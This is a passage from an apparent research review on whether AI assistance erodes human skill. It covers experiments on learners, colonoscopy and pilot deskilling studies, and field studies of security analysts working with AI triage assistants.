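In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how many points people lost when they asked for help. They analysed 124 adults solving logic puzzles that required putting six objects into the only order that satisfied five rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for a solved puzzle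 and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

| | No help available | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | n/a | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement from first to last phase, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People improved less the cheaper the help had been, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in improvement between the no-help and cheap-help groups passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level), and all three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase. The difference in speed is more convincing, with people in the cheap-help group taking about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had never had help (p = 0.01). Some of that may be time spent readjusting to working alone, which would shrink with practice.

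Wu and colleagues also used people's results in the middle phase to predict how well they would do in the last one. On average, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for people who hadn't. A SOC manager who judges juniors by the tickets they close with an assistant would probably make the same mistake.

The number of requests did not predict how much people improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did. One more minute of working alone, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster answers. The association is barely distinguishable from zero, and people again chose how long to think before asking. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

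### Students who learned more with AI

A larger experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of them were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and the group with access averaged 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

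These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. In March, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.25 standard deviations immediately and 0.27 a week later, and Fan's review cites the 0.27. Both versions show a gain, but the newer one gives less reason to think that all of it lasts.

Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and the gain shrinks to 0.15 standard deviations without those who admitted to it. In the second session, nobody broke the rules, and the students who had been allowed AI still wrote better essays without it, by 0.24 standard deviations. Cheating is a general problem for this kind of research. In an early pilot of the Trio study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform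 and record screens.

Students in this experiment had good reasons to use AI as a tutor, because the researchers told them their main task was to learn the topic and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a prize draw. They spent as much time learning as the group without AI, but shifted some of it from writing to reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's engineers knew a quiz was coming, but they had instructions to finish quickly and earned a flat fee. An analyst with a queue of alerts and a target for closing them is more like the engineers.

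The subject matter also differed. A student still has to understand and remember an AI's explanation of gene editing, but an AI that writes a working timer does the task the engineer was supposed to learn from. A triage assistant can do either, explaining to a junior analyst why a mobile carrier's IP addresses seem to jump between cities or just reporting that the sign-in looks legitimate.

Contractor and Reyes' positive result is in line with other research. Across 14 other studies, they calculate an average gain in unaided scores of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. So experiments do not generally find that AI harms learning. But they note that many studies in this field test systems adapted for teaching. Companies buy triage assistants to get through alerts faster.

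### Hints instead of answers

Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the assistant's design matters. They ran a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld solutions, and some without AI. As Fan summarises the results, compared with having no AI, the ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The hints version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

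The 17% here is relative to the other students' scores, so it is not comparable with Shen and Tamkin's 17. In the March version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report an exam loss of 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect in the Trio study. The hints result is encouraging, but failing to detect a loss doesn't prove that there was none. The result also shows how misleading practice scores can be, since students who more than doubled theirs did not do far better on the exam than students without AI.

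Some learners need more than prompts to reflect. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, in which specific instructions from an AI led to revisions more often than prompts to reflect did. Novices who got only the prompts often did not act on them. The trial measured whether students revised their work, not what they could do alone, but it gives a reason to doubt that less help always means more learning.

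### What researchers assigned and what people chose

Fan distinguishes the interface that researchers assign from how much of the thinking people then do themselves. Someone can click through hints without thinking, or study a finished answer closely. Fan counts three experiments, including those by Bastani and Alsaiari, that randomly assigned the interface or the type of feedback, but none that randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did.

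Most of the other experiments, including those by Shen and Tamkin and by Contractor and Reyes, randomly assigned access to AI and then observed how people used it. They can show the average effect of access in their setting. When they report that people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for answers, the two groups may have differed from the start. Contractor and Reyes, for example, found that students who had AI write for them submitted better essays but had no advantage a week later, and these students were only 9% of the AI users.

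The same pattern appears in trials by Liu and colleagues, which Fan cites. Among 1,222 participants, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the pattern every time. Even so, a SOC that tells its juniors to ask the assistant for explanations can't assume they will do as well as people who asked unprompted, because a junior in a hurry can request an explanation and ignore it.

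Fan also mentions an experiment by Barcaui that tested people after 45 days, an unusually long delay. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on the surprise test than those who had studied without it. Most of the other tests came within a week of the learning, so they provide little evidence about what accumulates over a year of work.

### Eight years of practice on Codeforces

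In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) covers a much longer period but does not observe AI use directly. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising and competing in programming, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a style of practice that AI would produce, in which users solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem and seldom retry quickly after an error. The outcome was each user's rating, which, like a chess rating, rises when the user does well against others in contests.

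Yao split the users by whether they had reached the finals of two elite competitions that prohibit outside help and supervise contestants in person. Among the 5,283 active users who hadn't, those whose style was one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a shortfall of about 6% of the average 300-point gain. Among the 1,407 finalists, Yao found no clear relationship. The shortfall was larger for people who started competing after AI coding tools appeared, and close to zero for those who started well before.

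In one of the elite competitions, newer contestants who had moved further towards the AI-like style tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who let it replace their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better.

The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The change in practice style did not clearly coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Finalists were also more likely than others to drop out of the sample for lack of activity, and when Yao loosened the activity requirement, the AI-like style was associated with smaller gains among finalists too. Contestants could also use AI in ordinary Codeforces contests, so ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided skill. The study is best read as a check on whether the short experiments are badly misleading about real practice.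 For most users they don't seem to be, though the effect is much smaller than in the Trio study.

### From learners to security analysts

Almost everyone in these studies was learning something new, so the results apply mainly to junior analysts who might fail to develop a skill. They provide little evidence about whether an expert with ten years of triage experience would lose one. Even Yao uses "erosion" to mean slower skill growth rather than decay.

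Experts are sometimes learners too. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience, those who coded by hand did better on average than those who used AI. The engineers who told Thurner and colleagues that they used AI to write scripts for unfamiliar devices were in a similar position. A senior analyst whose company moves to a new cloud provider could still have an excellent general sense of what an attack looks like but never learn what normal activity looks like on the new system.

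Junior analysts may also lose less learning by using an assistant than programmers do. A programmer who makes a mistake in Trio often gets an error message within seconds, and Wu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after every puzzle. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert usually isn't told. If people learn mostly by finding and fixing their own errors, juniors who triage by hand might learn more slowly than the hand coders did, and so would lose less by using an assistant. They would lose more in SOCs where a senior colleague reviews their decisions and tells them what they missed.

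*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), the study closest to security training, followed 309 students through a semester-long cybersecurity course with a built-in AI tutor and analysed 142,526 of their queries. One common style was to submit code and error messages repeatedly, much like the lowest-scoring group in the Trio study. But the paper related students' query styles to how many challenges they completed with the tutor available, so its results don't show how they would perform without it.

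In two studies of people at work, some skill remained or even improved after they used AI. Yao summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either poorly or well, which suggests that AI helped some of them learn and did the work that others would have learned from. If junior analysts split in the same way, a SOC that tracked only their average score would miss the ones who were falling behind.

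In the other study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a call centre's AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, perhaps because they had learned good answers from its suggestions. SOC analysts may not do as well in an outage, because noticing that an answer is wrong is harder to learn from examples than answering a customer quickly. Evidence about this skill in experienced professionals is also less reassuring. In one study, doctors who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies found fewer growths in those they did without it than they had before.

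## Skill loss in medicine and aviation

The most direct evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies and from airline pilots. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI systems for this task mark anything on the video that looks like a polyp.

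The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Unlike d', this rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, so it can fall even when the doctor performs just as well.

### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because the centres were in a separate trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived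 with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before it was introduced.

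But the patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, so diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly. The researchers had no data on inspection times and did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

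Most of the fall also came from the group's five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

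Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, and the study's data include only about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor, which seems far too few to erode a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to an AI's recommendations become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps might search just as passively when it is off. This would be more a bad habit than a lost ability, and it might disappear quickly.

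In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable detector might concentrate less on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel and judging which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay the same, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out a change of almost half in either direction. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that their study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, similarly rates such evidence as a signal from a design open to confounding.

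### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

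| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma of any size | Polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate | Same |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | On days without AI, while AI use continued on other days | After AI use had ended | Same |
| AI-assisted procedures per doctor | 39 | 181 | 93 |
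| Detection without AI, before and later | 28.4%, 22.4% | 28.3%, 27.2% | 31.9%, 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate to 39.5% while they used it, but they kept no clear gain afterwards. The experienced doctors did not benefit even while using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the system and used it half-heartedly. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

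The result for experienced doctors rules out a fall of more than about 5 percentage points, but a fall of 4 points is still possible and would matter to patients.

The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their overall detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because the three of the seven who had found fewer polyps from the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The other four doctors' rate went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The three doctors' rate fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but 56 procedures are too few to say whether they got worse.

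Patients in the last phase were also older, with a median age of 61 compared with 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make a doctor more likely to find a polyp. The published odds ratio of 1.03 appears to be adjusted for which doctor did each procedure but not for these differences, so it could hide a small decline.

The fixed order of the phases creates another problem. The less experienced doctors' last phase came, on average, about 17 months after their first, and one might expect them to improve in that time even without AI. No comparison group trained without AI, so the study can't show whether it held them back. The study is therefore better evidence about experienced doctors losing a skill than about new doctors failing to form one.

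### What could explain both results

The two studies may not conflict. A rough comparison of the odds ratios for experienced doctors, 0.69 and 0.93, gives p = 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. Both confidence intervals include reductions in the odds of 11% to 24%.

The doctors in Poland may also have missed mainly small adenomas. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would not have shown a drop in the detection of smaller ones.

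Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This is plausible, but a Japanese study counts against it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline, and those who started with good detection rates kept improving.

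The Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so three years of added experience could have masked a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds the result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors at the centre found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction seems unlikely to make doctors overlook half of all cancers, and a difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

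Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomised trials overstate AI's benefit, because exposure to AI has already weakened the skills of the doctors who do the unaided procedures. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* by randomising whole hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received AI, and went from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't. So weakened control groups don't fully explain AI's benefit.

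The trial did not test for deskilling, but its doctors would be good candidates for such a test. About three-quarters of those who answered a survey used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News. They therefore get much less unaided practice than the Polish doctors did. Researchers could have them work without AI for a few weeks and compare them with doctors who never had it. That comparison will soon be harder because the Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities.

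### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation taken away. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They made few serious errors without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, although only two of them ever practised flying this way.

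The pilots did much worse without the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and advances through each step of the route. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing that followed without a significant error. Nearly all could operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they made errors because they did not check the chart, work out where they were or decide what to do next. Three descended below the published minimum altitude.

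Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the cockpit's warning system and made the pilot's altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters, which still worked. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not compared the two. Noticing a problem and following it up are separate skills, and these pilots were weaker at the second. An analyst who senses that an AI summary is odd but closes the alert without opening the raw records makes the same mistake.

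Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this to suggest that pilots can keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A distracted pilot would also make more errors that day even with perfect skills.

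The pilots took the test only once, so it can't show that they used to do better. A loss is plausible, since all of them had trained on the older navigation equipment and none still practised with it. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their mental skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly. However, those people had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots at least watch the automation work.

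Hand-flying can suffer too. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues may have missed smaller losses because they counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. Automation is one reason some pilots lack practice, and another is that long-haul crews make only a few flights a month. The importance of recent practice suggests that a SOC analyst's years of service are a poor guide to how well they could take over from an AI today.

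Pilots may not notice their own loss of skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, they believed they were still highly skilled.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked at which mental skills fade first. It compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than planning and prediction did. Pilots also forgot how the automated systems worked, but not local facts such as the terrain around Phoenix. The groups were very small, and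 some problems had nothing to do with time away. For example, half of the pilots, including some who were still flying, had trouble programming a holding pattern.

Security practitioners told Hahn and colleagues that knowledge of tools fades but investigative reasoning lasts. The studies of pilots support the claim about tools but give reason to doubt the one about reasoning.

### How far the comparison with security goes

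Triage depends almost entirely on mental skills, which faded faster than hand-eye skills in the pilot studies. An AI assistant also gathers and combines records for the analyst, and those were among the skills that seemed to fade most in pilots who had stopped flying. Skill loss is therefore probably more likely in triage than in hand-flying.

Analysts may also get less practice than the doctors and pilots did. The Polish doctors worked without AI about half the time, and regulators require pilots to have recent flying practice. If a SOC lets an agent handle every alert of a certain type, its analysts may go months without investigating one.

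Security analysts also get worse feedback than pilots and doctors. A pilot who drifts off altitude hears an alert within seconds. A doctor can learn from the laboratory whether each growth they removed was an adenoma, though not which adenomas they missed. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may find out months later or never, and so has little chance to notice a decline in their own skill.

Managers would also struggle to notice the loss of skill, because real attacks are rare. The researchers in Poland had a baseline because the doctors found adenomas in 226 patients in the three months before AI arrived. If one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, a SOC would have to review more than two million alerts to find as many attacks.

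Unlike adenomas, attackers change their methods to avoid detection. An analyst who stops investigating can forget old techniques and never learn new ones. A retest that used only old cases would not show whether the analyst had learned the new ones. Some of what analysts forget, though, would soon have been obsolete. Analysts who work by hand can fall behind too, and an assistant that explains new attacks well might keep its users more up to date than they would be without it.

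Analysts usually have more time than doctors or pilots to make up for being out of practice. A doctor may not get another look at a polyp once the camera has passed it, and a pilot with a faulty airspeed reading may have to act within seconds. An analyst can look up a forgotten query, ask a colleague or reopen the alert the next morning. A rusty analyst may therefore be slow but still reach the right answer, except during a fast-moving attack.

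The passive looking that may explain the Polish result also seems less likely in an investigation, because an analyst working without AI has to choose which records to open and can't just wait for a cue. The risk is probably greater for someone scanning a long log or a large code change, who can look at every line without thinking about it.

Analysts can also use the time that AI saves for threat hunting or difficult investigations, which exercise much of the same judgement, but managers would have to assign that work. Cockpit automation was supposed to free pilots to concentrate on the flight's progress, yet Casner and colleagues found that pilots were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% without it.

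The Norwegian and Japanese results are mildly reassuring for experienced analysts who still investigate many alerts themselves. They are less relevant to a SOC where an agent does nearly all the triage, or to analysts who had only a year or two of practice before the agent arrived. Casner and colleagues warn that their good results for hand-flying rest on the assumption that pilots mastered the skill in the first place.

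## Field studies, interviews and surveys in security teams

Researchers have observed, interviewed and surveyed security analysts who use AI at work. Unlike the colonoscopy studies of doctors, none of these studies tested what analysts could still do without the AI. But they show which parts of the job analysts hand over, and so which skills they get less chance to practise.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

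*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 in their everyday work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts all worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and had volunteered to try the tool. More than half did Tier 1 triage, and all had three to five years of experience except for three interns.

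About 31% of the questions were about commands, the typed instructions that tell a computer what to do, which often appear in the records behind an alert. Analysts would paste in a command and ask what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about code and scripts.

Only about 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to understand evidence and make the decisions themselves. This is plausible, but the wording of a question is weak evidence of who made the judgement. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also inferred its purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps, so analysts could take a verdict from the answer without having asked for one. GPT-4 also had no access to the SOC's systems, and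 company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it would often have had too little information to judge an alert.

An analyst who can't read a command can't check an AI's explanation of it. Explanations from GPT-4 could teach analysts to read commands, or they could remove the need to learn. If analysts were learning, they should have asked less often about kinds of commands they had already asked about. Questions about commands became more frequent over the ten months, but the number of active analysts also grew, from 4 in the first month to 25 in the busiest one, so the total is weak evidence of whether any one analyst was learning.

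Use was also very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the questions, and Singh and colleagues class 34 of the 45 analysts as light users. If heavy use does erode skill, a team's average could hide a large loss in a few people.

The logs show that one analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months after apparent errors. The researchers did not assess GPT-4's accuracy or the outcome of the investigations, so the logs can't show how often an analyst believed a wrong answer.

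The Australian research agency CSIRO, which took part in the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data and the analysts' own accounts. This could show whether analysts' questions change as they gain experience, but not how they perform without the AI assistant.

### What analysts change in an AI's draft

Unlike GPT-4 at eSentire, which answered questions, the AI companion in the university SOC investigates the alert and drafts the report. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts used the companion, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

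| Part of the companion's draft | Share of tickets where analysts kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 91% |
| Recommended action | 69% |
| Verdict (harmless, uncertain or malicious) | 67% |

Analysts disagreed with the verdict on a third of the tickets, so they were not just approving whatever the AI wrote. They also added their own screenshots to 51 of the reports and, on 12 tickets, filled in evidence that the companion had missed. Banstola and colleagues take this behaviour as some reassurance about the fear that analysts will trust AI too much.

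However, nearly all of the disagreement went in one direction. Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one that the companion had not proposed. In all seven outright conflicts, the companion had labeled the case malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 "harmless" verdicts. Analysts reached a more serious verdict than the companion on only two tickets, both of which it had labeled uncertain.

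All 38 may have been harmless, since attacks are rare. But nobody independently rechecked them, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed a missed attack. It is good evidence that experienced analysts dismiss false alarms, but when checking an AI in a SOC, that is easier and less important than noticing the attacks it missed.

Analysts rarely used the companion until the researchers changed how it presented evidence. At first it reported its findings as text, and analysts used it on three tickets in four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the companion attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. After that change, analysts used it on another 105 tickets, and in the last four weeks they used it on about 48% of all the SOC's tickets.

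Screenshots are an improvement because the language model wrote only text and could not have invented the images. An analyst can quickly see that a reputation service flagged an address. But a screenshot can't show that the AI checked everywhere it should have. In the accountant's case, a genuine image of the phone company's record would make the summary more convincing without revealing the forwarding rule.

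Analysts could also rewrite the companion's standing instructions to match their own way of investigating. The median share of the draft kept in the final report was 98% with instructions an analyst had written, compared with 70% with the original ones. This looks like a good use of expertise, since analysts have to spell out which records matter and when to stop looking. But they need a routine worth writing down, and a newcomer would have to start from someone else's.

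Near the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When it was offline for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back. The analysts had come to prefer the Companion, but these remarks don't show that they had become unable to work without it. The researchers could have used the maintenance periods to compare the analysts' work with and without it, but the study reports no such comparison.

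The setting may also partly explain the analysts' care. The companion was an experiment that they used at their own risk, and its builders worked beside them. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if management formally approved the companion.

### When the figures describe the whole team

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes similar fieldwork at a multinational company, where two doctoral students spent six months in the SOC. The students worked with the analysts to build AI tools for writing database queries, identifying devices on the network and tracing the causes of incidents. The analysts were sceptical at first, but they too kept using the tools after the researchers refined them in response to the analysts' feedback.

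Hahn and colleagues observe that Microsoft's evaluations of Copilot for Security in operation report better triage and remediation overall, but don't establish how the product changes individual analysts' decisions. Overall results are useful to a company deciding whether to buy the product, but they can't reveal skill loss, because a team can resolve incidents faster while each member gets worse at investigating alone. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker catches the most errors on a normal day but has the least skilled people.

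Overall speed can also mislead when the task is writing. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together took less effort and could be easier to read. An analyst who has to explain in writing why an alert is harmless may notice that a step is missing, so handing over the writing could carry a risk even when the analyst still decides the verdict. None of the field studies examined whether analysts lose this chance when the AI writes the first draft.

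### What practitioners have seen and what they fear

Interviews can reveal reasons that logs don't record, though people may remember their own behaviour as better than it was. Thurner and colleagues interviewed seven analysts, nine engineers, three red teamers (who test defences by attacking them) and six managers or security chiefs between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used language models before.

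The researchers asked each person to rate the impact and likelihood of five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead a SOC to miss an attack. Because they were rating a prepared list, the result doesn't show which risks they would have named unprompted.

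Most participants blamed over-reliance on people more than on the technology, and Thurner and colleagues grouped their explanations into seven factors.

| Factor | What practitioners described |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts with less knowledge trust suggestions more than senior analysts do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use reduces people's ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically |
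| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less energy for critical evaluation |
| Presentation bias | The model gives coherent explanations even when it is wrong |
| Identification | People feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI |

Only familiarisation describes deskilling, and lack of expertise could include juniors who never developed the skill. The other five can affect an analyst who has lost none of it. If practitioners are right about them, even very well-trained SOC analysts could accept wrong verdicts at the end of a long shift.

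Thurner and colleagues marked each claim as experience or prediction. A few practitioners admitted from experience that they did not always verify the model's output. A SOC manager predicted that people would carry their trust in the model over from daily life to work and skip one review after another, and that the model would end up making more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it".

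The strongest warning about lost skill was also a prediction. One analyst compared reliance on AI to the decline of map reading and expected the problem to become "exponentially worse over time". The interviews contain first-hand reports of people skipping checks, but the vivid accounts of a SOC that has lost its skills are forecasts. These forecasts are worth testing because they come from people who know the work well.

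The paper's tables label a finding as experience-based even if it rests on only one participant's experience. The reviewers who accepted the paper warned that this can make a finding look more established than it is. However, people who skip checks have an obvious reason not to tell an interviewer, so the practice may be more common than participants reported.

### Experts catch the errors, juniors get the help

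Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought junior staff benefit most from using one. Both views could be true, although Thurner and colleagues see a conflict between them. Junior analysts have the most to learn from a model's correct answers but are the least able to recognise its wrong ones. Average performance could then improve while the worst mistakes became harder to catch.

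Two of the SOCs had already deployed AI to help new staff. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described an assistant that trains recruits, especially at an office in India with high turnover. He or she said that onboarding was "now much faster". The assistant also writes new test questions for each skill and level, so people can't pass by memorising old ones. The new questions test whether people have learned something, but answering questions about triage is easier than finding the one malicious alert in a queue.

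An engineer at another company had set up an assistant that juniors could question about the SOC's many systems. The engineer explained that senior staff have more time for important work if juniors "ask the tool instead of us". Juniors who are embarrassed to ask a colleague may also ask an AI more questions. But seniors can also tell from a junior's questions what the junior has misunderstood. Without those conversations, the SOC may find it harder to notice which juniors are falling behind.

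### Safeguards on paper and in use

Practitioners proposed more safeguards than they used. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Many suggested training models further on security data, but nobody had done so. Participants recommended keeping models on private servers to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 reported using public commercial services in their SOC. One security chief described employees forwarding data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

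Practitioners described human review, by contrast, as standing practice. One engineer said that experienced colleagues read the output and cross-check it manually. This is encouraging, but skill loss would weaken this safeguard. A SOC that relies on its experts to catch the AI's errors needs to know whether they still can, and it needs a way to train more experts.

Many participants wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answers. Others doubted that this would help, because a model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong conclusion and cite sources that don't support it. Hahn and colleagues mention a field study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a tool that explained an AI's output, and the tool did not make them more accurate. Explanations are probably most useful to people who already know what a good one would contain.

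One engineer argued that over-reliance would not matter if models became good enough never to make errors. That is true, but a model that made even rare errors would still raise Bainbridge's problem, because those errors would reach people who seldom see any.

### How many teams use AI

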